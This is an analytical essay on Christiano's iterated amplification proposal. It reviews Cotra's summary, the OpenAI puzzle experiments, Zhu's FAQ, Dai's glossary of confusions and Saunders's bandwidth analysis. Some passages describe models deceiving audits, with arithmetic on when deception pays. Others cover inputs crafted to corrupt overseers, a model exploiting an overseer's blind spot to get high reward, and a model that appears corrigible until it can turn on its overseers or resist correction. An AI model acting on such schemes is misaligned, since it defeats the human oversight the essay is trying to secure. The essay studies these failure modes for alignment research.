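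Cotra hopes that the team stays aligned because each copy of A[0] keeps acting as a human assistant would. If the team is aligned and the training is narrow enough to introduce no new behaviour, then A[1] should be aligned too. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this kind of argument in the critique MIRI published. He argued that a large group that understands something its members do not does not inherit their alignment. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for producing Chinese replies. The room can order a meal in Chinese, but the man cannot make it order what he likes.

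Christiano replied that he was not arguing that a system is aligned because its parts are. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he wants to start with weak agents that have no such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. This claim is more demanding than Cotra's because it requires checking how the copies work together as well as how each behaves. It also makes Yudkowsky's objection more specific, since the question becomes whether people can combine agents into a much more capable system without such pressures.

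### The disputed pseudocode

Cotra's pseudocode starts with a random model, which puzzled some readers, and one of them wanted it to start with Distill(H) instead. Someone correctly replied that H can ignore the random model in the first round. Christiano and colleagues confirm this in the OpenAI paper, writing that their model behaves randomly at first, so the combined system is essentially equivalent to the human expert. The suggested change would only write the first pass through the loop as a separate line.

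Another reader noticed that in the personal-assistant example the amplified team "takes over the role of H as the overseer", and proposed changing the code so that the team replaces H. Someone else answered that H is always the same human, who gets a better assistant each time. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, also reads the loop this way and includes the human in every round of his version of the formula.

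The code is correct here too, and the confusion comes from the prose. H alone oversees A[0], and afterwards oversees as part of a team. Cotra's functions distinguish these roles, since Distill takes an "overseer" as input and Amplify takes a "human" and an "AI", but her example uses the letter H for both.

### The nearly human-level first model

Cotra asks readers to assume that A[0] acquires nearly human-level abilities, and says that this would take a much more powerful kind of imitation learning than existed at the time. In a discussion with Christiano, Vladimir Slepnev argued that if the first assistants, such as A[0], already required something close to uploading, the hypothetical technology of running a person's mind on a computer, the later rounds of the scheme would hardly be needed. He reasoned that a trusted team of uploads working at high speed could stop dangerous AIs from being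 built and work out what to do next.

Christiano answered that the first model did not need this. Developers could train it with existing reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation, and he expected it to be better than people at some things and worse at others. Slepnev then quoted one of Cotra's conditions for success, which calls for a fast agent that "behaves as H would have behaved" and keeps the important aspects of what H values. Christiano called the wording about behaviour "wrong/sloppy". He said H's intelligence was a rough upper bound for the model, which did not have to reach it.

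Slepnev still thought that an agent with all of H's important values would have to be much like a human, because human values are so complicated. Christiano replied that the agent would try to help H get what H wants, but would represent most of H's values only indirectly, as whatever the operator wants. This correction matters more than the one about ability, because under Cotra's wording, a model that fails to absorb some of H's values has failed at alignment, even if it is willing to ask.

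The correction that Christiano said he would probably make never appeared, although the sequence version came out after the discussion. A commenter pointed this out under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* and listed two misleading sentences, the condition that Slepnev had quoted and the assumption about A[0]. Both were still there in April 2026. Christiano had talked about correcting only the paragraph containing the condition, and had said that the descriptions in the body of the post, where the sentence about A[0] appears, were mostly fine. That sentence is a reasonable simplification for an example, but it misleads readers who take it as a requirement of the scheme.

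In his critique, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would already have to be superintelligent, so developers would need to control a dangerous system before they could begin. If they settled for a cruder imitation, they would lose the assurance of safety that came from copying humans. In his replies on the MIRI page, Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He wanted imperfect imitations that make plenty of mistakes but do no harmful optimisation, so that a less intelligent model would be less useful without being less aligned. This required both informed oversight and reliable models, and he wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

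### What Cotra's conditions leave out

Cotra does not mention in her post that the scheme depended on those two things. She presents the scheme as a high-level outline and gives three conditions that seem necessary but are probably not sufficient. Distillation and amplification must each robustly preserve alignment, and at least some human experts must be able to keep amplifying their abilities without limit. She says that Ought was gathering evidence on the two conditions that concern amplification, but mentions no such work on distillation.

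The word "robustly" covers several problems that Christiano treated separately, and her own example can illustrate them:

- A copy of the assistant might misread one calendar in a thousand, which is a matter for reliability amplification.
- Someone might send an email worded so that every copy misunderstands it, and security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find.
- The assistant might recommend a supplier for reasons H can't see, in which case H needs informed oversight to judge the recommendation.
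- The assistant might behave well throughout its training and then, on receiving a message unlike any it has seen, send the client's money to a stranger. Christiano hoped to prevent this with training aimed at a model's worst-case behaviour as well as its average.

Christiano listed most of these as possible fatal obstacles in *Prize for probable problems*, which he posted the same month. The winning entries mostly dealt with matters that Cotra had left out. Cotra never mentions corrigibility, and Wei Dai received $5,000 for his points about the difficulty of learning it in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security amplification. He argued that a group of copies that can answer general questions can probably also carry out any computation, so an attacker might get the group to run a harmful program even if no copy sees enough of the input to be corrupted by it.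 William_S received the remaining $2,000 for explaining a constraint on the design that would make people less optimistic about the design.

Langlois also raised an unsuccessful objection that resembles Slepnev's. He reasoned that if the final agent is aligned with H, it and every agent before it must somehow contain H's values. Developers who could preserve those values through every round could presumably distil them from H directly and skip the rest. A commenter answered that the first model is supposed to learn corrigibility from H, and that a much later one learns the values of whoever is using it. Langlois said his objection applied equally to corrigibility. The reply was that distillation is meant to start from a powerful corrigible agent and produce a faster one, and that developers could skip amplification if they could do this without the more powerful agent.

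Cotra is brief about competitiveness too. Near the start of her post, she says she hopes that an AI trained with IDA will stay aligned "while achieving state of the art performance at runtime". She sensibly expects it to run efficiently because the finished product is an ordinary learned model with an unusual training history. She says she has not explored whether the training itself would require too many resources.

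A commenter on the prize post quoted Cotra's sentence about alignment and performance as evidence that Christiano was giving people too hopeful an impression. The commenter argued that splitting tasks into very small pieces might keep a system safe but would lose skills that people cannot explain, such as a translator's feel for language. Larger pieces would preserve those skills, along with anything harmful in the people the system learned from. Christiano replied that the sentence was meant to assume the system was not learning from a harmful source, and granted that it was "slightly misleading" if humans count as one.

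Cotra's post is still a good introduction to the loop. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) called the post easy to understand but limited in scope, and Gabe M's *Iterated Distillation-Amplification, Gato, and Proto-AGI [Re-Explained]* (2022) rewrote it for people new to alignment.

### A training signal for tasks beyond human scale

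The OpenAI paper starts with the lack of a training signal for such tasks, a problem machine learning researchers would recognise whatever they thought about advanced AI. Christiano and colleagues point out that people could wait several years to see how an economic policy turned out, but that a model would learn very slowly from such feedback.

If developers reward user-reported satisfaction instead, an agent could raise it by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating people into giving high ratings. This is close to Cotra's worry about broad training, but here it is an argument for a better signal rather than the central question.

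The paper also specifies the amplification and distillation procedures, which Cotra left open. In amplification, the expert, H, answers a question by asking the current model, X, a series of subquestions, reading each answer before deciding what to do next. In distillation, X learns by supervised learning, which means it is trained on pairs of questions and answers until it can predict the answers. The authors say future work could instead use imitation learning or a reward that X learns to maximise.

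They also add a component that is not in Cotra's post. Consulting a human for every training example would be far too expensive, so they train another model, H′, to predict what H would do. H′ learns to choose subquestions and combine the answers, which should take much less data than learning to do the whole task. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the system records every subquestion, answer and decision.
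2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to predict the answers that H′ and X produced together.

At first, X's answers are random and often useless. H can answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into simple ones, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. The team always stays a little ahead of X, which keeps learning from it. The procedure therefore doesn't need a first model close to the expert's level, like Cotra's A[0], and X starts far below it.

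In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei state the assumptions about people more explicitly than the paper does. They assume that a person can identify the smaller parts of a task and do very small instances of it. For example, a person defending a computer network might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. A very small instance of this task is deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

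The announcement is carelessly worded on one important point. It says that "in our implementation" training begins with demonstrations from humans, but the next paragraph says that the researchers had not yet used an actual human. A reader who stopped after the description of the method would think that people had taken part in the experiments.

### Five puzzles and no human expert

The researchers replaced the expert with an algorithm they wrote. It could split each of five kinds of puzzle, and they counted how often training had to call it.

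| Task | What the model had to work out | How the algorithm split the question | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeating one shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times | Do half the shuffles, then the other half, and one more if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, and combine them | 6,000 |
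| Union find | The label on the group that contains a given point, among 64 points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all strings of six binary digits that match a pattern | Replace the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

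Suppose we want to know where item x ends up after 13 shuffles. The algorithm queries X for the position of x after six shuffles, queries it again for where the item in that position goes after six more, and then looks up the effect of the last shuffle. X can answer questions about six shuffles only if it has already learned from a team that split the six shuffles into two sets of three. The algorithm can answer questions about three shuffles without X, by looking up three single shuffles in a row.

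These lookups, which the researchers call primitive questions, are always correct, and the system gets the facts of each puzzle through them. X is therefore never given a correct answer to a hard question unless the team works it out, but the team builds on facts that contain no errors. A person estimating the cost of a tram line has no comparable source of error-free facts.

The method for finding shortest paths includes some error checking. The algorithm queries X for a good first step, then gets an alternative by either querying X again or choosing a neighbouring point at random. It checks that each suggestion is a neighbour and, if both are, uses X to judge which is closer to the destination. Each round can improve on X's current guess in this way. If a later check finds inconsistent answers, the algorithm returns a question mark instead of a number. The procedure resembles Christiano's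 reliability amplification on a very small scale, though here an exact test can show whether two points are connected.

### Results

X learned all five tasks, with at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation, because the system had to generate its own training data. It called X and H′ three to ten times to produce each answer, then trained X on that answer about ten times before discarding it.

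The methods differed most in how much supervision they needed. Ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations with the algorithm that stood in for the expert. Christiano and colleagues expect messier tasks to require many more consultations, since H′ might have to be something like a high-quality language model. But they think that learning to split a task will generally still require much less supervision than learning to do it from examples. The small number of consultations is evidence for Christiano's hope that a slow and expensive overseer can still train a capable model.

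The researchers also measured the accuracy lost in each round. X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level easier, because the team needed several correct answers from X. These losses accumulate, so the count of 2^n − 1 simulated people overstates capability. In five exactly defined puzzles with at most a few levels, the losses stayed small enough for X to learn the tasks.

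In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano had set a stricter standard than a doubling of computation. He wanted the proportion of resources used for alignment to shrink towards zero as AI systems became more complex, and said that even a constant overhead of 100% over an unaligned AI would make him pessimistic. This doubling does not mean that amplification fails his test, because the paper compares it with supervised learning on known answers, which would not be available for the tasks he cares about. The experiments were too small to show whether the proportion would fall.

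The experiments also do not show whether people can split up real problems, as "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" says plainly. The paper argues by analogy that they can, since human organisations often outperform individuals. It adds that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. The team need not be efficient, because even a result 10 per cent better than X's own gives X something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so a task need not suit parallel work. The organiser does not have to manage incentives or office politics, because every copy has been trained only to solve the problem it receives.

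### What remains of corrigibility

The last of those advantages assumes what Christiano's blog posts try to establish. If training could guarantee that each copy cared only about the problem it was given, much of the alignment problem would already be solved. The paper also does not mention corrigibility, which in the sequence is the reason to hope that models will keep helping people even when training has gone slightly wrong.

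In its place, Christiano and colleagues describe how X learns what people want. Comparing two transit systems involves value judgements, such as how to weigh costs against benefits and which risks to accept. H makes these judgements when combining the answers to subquestions, and the authors hope that X will learn them along with the skill of answering. Someone who knew only the paper would conclude that alignment means absorbing the expert's goals from many worked examples. Christiano had corrected a similar reading in his discussion with Slepnev, where he said that the agent would mostly hold H's values indirectly, by wanting to help.

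X learns only the team's answers, and the paper points out that it may reach them in a completely different way, perhaps by rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. The paper treats this flexibility as a strength, because working through every subquestion is often inefficient. It might worry a reader of the blog, though, because people can follow the team's reasoning step by step but may not be able to follow X's. Two models that give the same answers in training can differ on a question that neither has seen, which is why Christiano gave so much attention to informed oversight and worst-case behaviour.

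Reward raises a similar difficulty. Alex Zhu's FAQ had already warned against mistaking imitation for the whole proposal, yet Cotra's example and all five experiments in the OpenAI paper rely on copying the team's output. The paper's authors list this among their simplifications and say that in many important applications they would expect to learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximise it. They leave that step to future work and do not discuss what X might do to earn a high score from a team that did not understand its actions.

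## FAQs and lists of misunderstandings

In July 2018, three months before the OpenAI paper, Alex Zhu described reward-based training as the main thing keeping the models aligned in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018). He wrote the FAQ for people who had already read about the proposal and were confused by it, as he had been, and referred newcomers to Cotra's summary.

An introduction like Cotra's assumes no prior knowledge and can leave out whatever would slow a newcomer down. FAQs and lists of misunderstandings are written for readers who already have wrong ideas about the subject, and they give the most space to the points people most often misunderstand. Zhu's FAQ has four questions on corrigibility and none explaining the basic loop, so anyone who read it first would learn the finer points before the basic method.

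Zhu calls the FAQ's contents "my own views of Paul's views", and he checked them with Christiano many times. Christiano found serious errors in earlier drafts and asked him to correct them, though Zhu does not list them. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he did not want to spend much effort arguing with the FAQ until he knew how far Christiano endorsed it. Zhu added a note to the introduction saying that Christiano would have put many small points differently, but had no major disagreements and endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views.

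Zhu says the goal is to let people build assistants of any power that can compete with unaligned AI and that only try to help their operators. Such assistants could help as 1,000 competent people working together for ten years could, but faster and more cheaply. They could not guarantee an end to nuclear war or make centuries of philosophical progress. One reader thought this made the aim sound too modest, because Christiano wanted aligned systems to be at least 90 per cent as efficient as their unaligned competitors at any objective. The reader was right about the standard for competitiveness, which is much more demanding than the phrase "substantially assist" suggests.

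### Approval and audits

Many people objected that human values are too complicated for an AI to learn. Zhu replies that the AI instead learns to seek short-term approval. Approval of an action is something like the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give if they had just seen the AI take it. Even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they would give a low rating to an attempt to kill or manipulate them.

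A model trained to win approval might only appear to deserve it. Developers would therefore also train the model to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants. The overseer would pick actions at random, examine their explanations thoroughly, and penalise the model severely for anything subversive. Zhu compares this to a tax audit, and says that even someone 99 per cent sure of getting away with evasion would not try it if the punishment were terrible enough.

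A little arithmetic shows what the comparison assumes. Let p be the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects a deception, g the gain from an undetected deception, and L the penalty for a detected one. Deception does not pay if

p × d × L > (1 − p × d) × g

If the overseer audits one action in a hundred and the audits catch every deception, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. If audits catch only half of all deceptions, it has to be more than 199 times the gain. A harsher penalty can make up for rare audits, but no penalty is enough if audits never catch deception. The calculation also assumes that the penalty can still be applied after a deception succeeds, which may not be true if the deception puts the model beyond its developers' control.

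Zhu's argument requires the overseer to be much more capable than the model it audits. He describes each round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation, so the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the overseeing team. The team can therefore examine every part of the new model's reasoning, but it rarely does because of the resources required.

Engels and colleagues later estimated how often oversight succeeds when overseers are weaker than the systems they oversee. They modelled oversight in several levels and calculated how many levels gave the best chance of success. In their numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52 per cent of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. (In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about 91 per cent.)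 These results come from particular games and do not measure Christiano's scheme, but they suggest that a chain of overseers may fail well before the gap between the first overseer and the final system becomes enormous.

Even a strong overseer needs the model to explain itself honestly. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees that a model's explanations match its reasoning, but he expects honesty to be the easiest policy because false explanations tend to prove inconsistent under questioning. One commenter objected that this begs the question, and asked how an overseer that needs the explanation to understand the action could tell whether the explanation is correct. The commenter thought this might be possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, but did not think Zhu's example of a boss questioning an employee established this. According to Zhu, getting comprehensible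 descriptions of a model's reasoning was the problem Christiano was working on most at the time.

Zhu also considers an assistant that reasons only in ways its operator approves of but still accidentally leads the operator to a terrible conclusion. He calls this a potentially severe problem but does not think it rules out the scheme. A very capable human assistant could do the same, and Christiano was not trying to prevent such accidents.

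### Why the models should stay corrigible

One of Zhu's imagined questioners points out that in a long chain of delegation, the person a hundred levels down may be working towards something very different from what the first manager wanted. If each handover preserved 99 per cent of the instruction, only about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred of them. Zhu agrees, and says this is why Christiano wants to preserve corrigibility, rather than alignment alone, from one model to the next. Zhu describes corrigibility as alignment together with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible model checks with its overseer when in doubt, so a misunderstanding does not have to pass down the whole chain.

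Corrigibility could presumably get distorted in the same way. In reply, Zhu attributes to Christiano the intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core that people should find easy to teach, and that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so. Zhu compares such an agent to a person who cares about the truth and knows that their own reasoning is flawed. This person looks for their blind spots, gets better at finding them, and ends up with truer beliefs. He reports that Christiano also thought models might be unable to learn corrigibility safely, or that corrigibility might not be robust, and that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if either were true.

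Yudkowsky accepted that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values do, but expected it to be very hard to find by training on human-labelled examples. He thought almost any detailed way of thinking pushes an agent away from deferring to others. Another commenter suspected that many models would seem corrigible until they had the chance to turn on their overseers. Christiano answered that the overseer would judge the model's actions, test how it behaved in hypothetical situations, and look inside it mainly to help find situations worth testing.

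A further comment identified a gap in the induction. Christiano hoped to guarantee that each system performs well on average and never works against human control. Even if the amplified team meets both conditions, the next model is safe only if the team notices any harmful optimisation that training introduces into it. A team that meets both conditions could still miss a rare kind of fault. The commenter concluded that the argument also needs a guarantee that the team can detect violations in the models it trains, including failures in those models' own ability to detect violations. This seems right, and it shows how much the scheme depends on informed oversight.

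Zhu's imagined questioner worries that each round of imitation will lose small things, and that the model could be badly misaligned after a hundred rounds. Zhu replies that imitation is mostly there to get the new model started. Most of the assurance of alignment comes from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified team helps to specify the reward, and from training against situations designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. He says it is a common misconception that the agenda consists of running an aligned assistant for longer, imitating the result and repeating, as in AlphaGo Zero. That description explains how the models become more capable but omits the inspections meant to keep them safe.

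### HCH without the humans

Zhu defines HCH in the usual way, as a tree of humans in boxes, but then tells readers to picture a corrigible assistant in the boxes instead, such as a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia, which developers keep weak by limiting how long it can reflect. He adds that no distilled model ever thinks like an HCH. The amplified team comes closest, while it is dividing up a task.

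The definition and the warning are hard to reconcile. One reader commented under the FAQ that they had thought the helpers were copies of the human in HCH and trained models in iterated amplification, but that the warning had left them unsure of the difference. The reader's assumption was correct for the ideal tree as Christiano first described it. What a real series of models approximates depends on the system developers start with, and Zhu's warning makes more sense as a point about that dependence. He says he was still confused about the sense in which an HCH would approve of a trained model's thinking.

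In September 2019, Issa Rice, who runs Issawiki, asked how HCH, iterated amplification, debate (in which two AIs argue before a human judge) and several similar ideas differed. Rice suggested nine features for comparing them, such as who splits the questions and who gives the feedback. The main reply distinguished the ideas more simply, by what it would take to carry them out. HCH is theoretical, because it would need unlimited computation. People can try factored cognition without any machine learning, though very inefficiently. Iterated amplification needs machine learning to approximate HCH with a manageable amount of computation.

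The person replying also distinguished two meanings of "agent": the worker that the scheme starts with, which they assumed to be about as capable as a human, and the whole system of workers, which becomes superhuman. They described the basic form of HCH as a single chain of helpers. Rice pointed out that Zhu had described a tree, and the person replying checked and agreed with Zhu.

### Two billion years of reflection

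Neither picture of HCH shows that a tree of ordinary reasoners could solve every problem. Zhu argues that difficult insights are chains of easier ones, and illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. He asks whether a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove it, given enough time. He supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 could do so in 2,000 years, and that a person 20 points lower needs 100 years for every year's progress by the cleverer one. Going from 180 to 120 takes three such steps:

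2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

The multiplication is correct, but the exact numbers hardly matter because Zhu only needs the time to be finite. If each step multiplied the time by 10, the proof would take two million years, and if by 1,000, two trillion. He assumes that every step has some finite exchange rate, so that whatever a person with an IQ of 140 can work out in a year, a person with an IQ of 120 can work out eventually. This is nearly the same as the claim he is trying to support, and it fails if the proof requires an idea that the less intelligent person could never form, even with unlimited time.

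Extended to lower IQs, the same reasoning also gives 200 billion years for an IQ of 100 and 20 trillion for 80, and it never reaches an IQ at which no amount of time is enough. But Zhu reports that Christiano thinks most humans above some threshold of intelligence can reason about everything given enough time, and does not think chimpanzees can. The exchange rate must therefore become infinite somewhere, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether that happens above or below an IQ of 120.

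Zhu's evidence for the first premise is that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. These were many different people, who had decades to master others' discoveries and could specialise in what they were good at. It takes a further assumption to conclude that one person could reflect for 2,000 years without forgetting anything or getting stuck.

Iterated amplification also replaces the long life with many short ones. Two billion years is about 730 billion days. If n perfect rounds supply 2^n − 1 simulated people, 40 rounds would supply over a trillion, more than enough if each worked for a day. The difficulty is passing on what each of them has understood. In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagined workers who know only arithmetic and exist for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation,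 a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no obvious everyday metaphor. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for a day would even invent fire or the wheel.

Zhu discusses a similar case, in which people who don't know calculus have to build a rocket. He thinks strong HCH might manage it, because its members can write to a shared memory and act as workers in a larger system, like ants in a colony, though he is unsure of the details. This might make HCH capable enough, but Yudkowsky compared this arrangement to the Chinese Room.

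Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that they disagreed about whether people can split up intellectual work, and that he hoped to settle the question by experiment. In *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) he still treated it as an open question whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

### How much the overseer may read

William Saunders, who had entered Christiano's prize contest as William_S, pointed out a further restriction on the workers. In an April 2018 post that Zhu recommends, he wrote that Christiano's posts suggested two different pictures of the overseer.

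Saunders described one kind of overseer as high-bandwidth, meaning a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much of the material as time allows. Cotra's H, who delegates emails and budgets, fits this description. The danger is that an input of the kind security amplification is meant to guard against could corrupt one copy of the overseer, which could then pass that input to others. The more copies there are, the more likely one is to fail.

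A low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to see only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else to other copies unread. In the tram example, no helper could read a whole page of a passenger survey. A helper might see one short phrase and a few labels for material that other helpers will look at.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano explained how small the set of questions would have to be. He estimated that one person writing a test question every 30 seconds during working hours could produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people could produce two million. If they deliberately looked for inputs that might corrupt the overseer, he thought they would find such inputs 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. A search equivalent to 100 million random questions was therefore feasible. He felt "pretty safe" relying on that many questions not to include an attack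 and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, but did not know at what point between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

Saunders converted these numbers into phrase lengths. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word phrases, and a set of 10³⁰ inputs covers phrases of about seven words. Because the set is finite, developers could record the person's response to every input and replace the person with the resulting table. Saunders suggested this as a test, since anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

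Under the restriction, the system loses skills that people cannot explain, such as a translator's feel for language. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse if no translator could see a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped it could compensate by learning to use outside expertise, including that of human translators, as long as the skills it kept were enough for general reasoning.

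Vision may suffer less. Christiano had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters make simpler and simpler claims about a picture until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at one pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. If so, the system could work back up from pixels to the claim that the picture shows a cat. A commenter on Saunders's post doubted that this would work for photographs of two people who look alike, because people can often tell such faces apart without being able to say how.

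Developers would also need to know in advance how to split tasks safely, and an unsafe split can seem sensible. Saunders pointed out that asking what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values, produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which corrigibility was meant to avoid. A person who saw the whole task might notice the problem, but a table of responses to short phrases would guard against it only if its designers had anticipated it.

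Saunders was more nervous about the proposal after working this out. He thought people might find it plausible because they pictured capable humans reading and thinking, and then gain confidence from Christiano's optimism, which was mostly about the low-bandwidth version. A commenter suggested using a high-bandwidth system briefly to design the low-bandwidth one, since a tree of 10¹⁵ helpers might be safe even if one of 10²⁰ was not. Someone else warned that if an attack corrupted the high-bandwidth system, that system could hide the same attack in the design it produced.

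### Words whose meaning changed

Wei Dai kept getting confused about points that he and Christiano had already settled. When he read one of Christiano's clarifications, he strongly felt that he had heard it before. He collected eleven such points in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (Dai, 2019), partly as reminders to himself, and asked readers to add their own.

Most of the entries are about terminology. Christiano used "alignment" in a narrow sense, and sometimes kept doing so even after settling on the term "intent alignment". "Strategy stealing", a term from game theory, means finding strategies that gain resources and influence as effectively as a competitor's, not copying anyone. "Act-based agent" originally meant a simple AI that tries to do what a human would do, but people later used it for one that tries to satisfy someone's short-term preferences on reflection.

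The word "preferences" caused the most confusion. According to Dai, Christiano usually means what people would want after thinking for a long time with helpful AI assistants, not what they would say if asked now. One reader illustrated this with AlphaZero: its long-term preference is to win the game, its short-term preference is the move its network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a long search. Another reader complained that the ideal was simply called "preferences", while what developers were likely to train a model on by accident had the longer name "preferences-as-elicited".

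Zhu's FAQ is misleading here if taken literally. A rating from someone who has just seen an action is a preference as elicited, and a model could raise it by being charming. Amplification is supposed to bring ratings closer to what the person would want on reflection, because a team can spend a long time on a judgement. If the team is poor at this, a model that maximises the team's ratings will learn the wrong thing even when training works perfectly.

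The meaning of "preferences" also affects corrigibility. Dai noted that an AI might correctly learn that its user wants to be able to correct it and still resist correction, either because it misjudges what the user would want on reflection or because the user would not want corrigibility on reflection. He had once taken "corrigible" to mean "based on short-term preferences". He now saw acting on those preferences as one way to achieve corrigibility, which works because they probably include the user's wish to stay in control.

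He also thought it very misleading to call the AI corrigible to its user. In practice, it would have to satisfy the combined preferences of the user, the developer and perhaps government agencies, and would probably refuse many of the user's attempts to modify it. Zhu's phrase "under their operators' control" avoids the word "user" but leaves unclear whose wishes count when the operators disagree.

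### What distillation usually means

One entry in Dai's list reads "distill ≈ RL". Dai explains that summaries often describe distillation as supervised learning, but Christiano and others working on the proposal usually have reinforcement learning in mind. A reader asked whether imitation played such a small part that Dai could leave it out. The reader quoted Christiano as saying that he would prefer to design schemes around imitation and reinforcement learning together, and also quoted Zhu's answer, which includes both.

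The comments on *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), a post that Saunders had published that February, are good evidence for Dai's reading. Saunders wrote that he usually thought of the imitation version. Christiano replied that he usually mentioned reinforcement learning when describing the scheme, except perhaps in his post on AlphaGo Zero. He added that he expected to start from a model trained to predict text in any case, which is close to Zhu's account of imitation as a way to get started. The person who answered Rice, however, called the imitation version "the canonical example" and said the explanatory articles were about it. So "distill ≈ RL" describes Christiano's intention fairly well, but it poorly reflects what people had read.

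William_S set out what the reward version would do. The current model proposes an answer X to a question Y, and the amplified team, M₂, judges how good it is. Training then changes the model in the direction

M₂("How good is answer X to Y?") × ∇ log p(X)

where p(X) is the probability that the model gives to X, and ∇ marks the direction of change that would increase log p(X) fastest. Answers with high scores become more likely relative to the others. With unlimited computation and perfect training, the model ends up giving whichever answer the team would score highest.

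Dai asked in the comments what would happen if the team had a blind spot. Suppose the team scores good answers 0.8 but would score a worthless answer 1.0, and the model produces that answer once in a million attempts. In ten million attempts the model will produce it about ten times, and each time training will favor it over the good answers. A model that only copies the team's answers will not learn the worthless one unless the team gives it.

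William_S agreed about the danger but thought imitation shared it, because a person in the team might search through all possible answers for the one with the highest score, and the model would copy the result. He hoped the team could use more computing power to check each answer as the number of attempts grew, or avoid accepting a bad answer by rejecting many good ones. Neither solution existed yet, and he said both had "IOU status".

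This is close to the problem of outer alignment, the question of whether the training objective is the right one, even if the model learns it perfectly. Dai wrote that earlier texts, including Christiano's post on reward engineering, had not described this problem for distillation by reinforcement learning. Some readers were still unsure what the equivalent problem would be for supervised learning.

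### An unfinished list

Zhu and Dai both hoped to clear up misunderstandings, but some of the uncertainty came from unresolved questions in the proposal itself. Zhu ends with four open problems: guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case, extracting useful information from a model's reasoning, defining corrigibility precisely, and amplifying abilities without introducing misalignment. He says the agenda is "not very close" to completion, and that people often mistake Christiano's optimism about it for a belief that he already has a solution.

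A reader of Dai's list was still unsure of the main reason to expect the resulting systems to avoid catastrophe. Human imitation or approval might be a safe starting point that amplification keeps safe, nearly corrigible systems might become more corrigible, or someone might invent training methods for the worst case. The reader thought Yudkowsky had assumed the first reason and Christiano had corrected him with the last. In the replies that MIRI published, however, Christiano also relied on informed oversight and successful amplification.

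## Long accounts by outsiders, with Christiano's corrections

In the summer of 2019, Chi Nguyen spent about four weeks of a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford trying to work out what Christiano was proposing. She had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. She meant to restructure and correct her write-up, but published it unrevised in August 2020 as *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. Christiano reviewed the first third to half of it, and she included his comments word for word beside the passages they correct.

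MIRI had used the same format for Yudkowsky's critique. Nguyen's mistakes are better evidence of what the existing explanations taught people, because she was a newcomer trying to get the proposal right, while Yudkowsky was an experienced critic looking for flaws. Her policy of being "wrong rather than vague" also made her mistakes easy to find.

Nguyen believed no existing resource was both easy to understand and complete. She found Christiano's sequence quite difficult. Cotra's summary and a video by Robert Miles were easy but gave few details. Zhu's FAQ clarified important points but didn't show how they fit into the whole agenda, and a long podcast interview with Christiano explained some intuitions but was not comprehensive. She wanted a full account that people without technical training could follow.

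Christiano's last comment appears where Nguyen defines distillation and amplification, before she introduces HCH. The EA Forum version says only that he reviewed "part" of the summary. Nguyen realised after publishing that people might assume Christiano had checked the second half, and the LessWrong version now says that he did not get to it.

### What the proposal is meant to prevent

Nguyen first describes the goal as an AI that does not optimise for something harmful, does not take control from people and "doesn't make catastrophic mistakes". Christiano corrected the last part, writing that the proposal is meant to avoid only intentional catastrophic actions and that even an aligned AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

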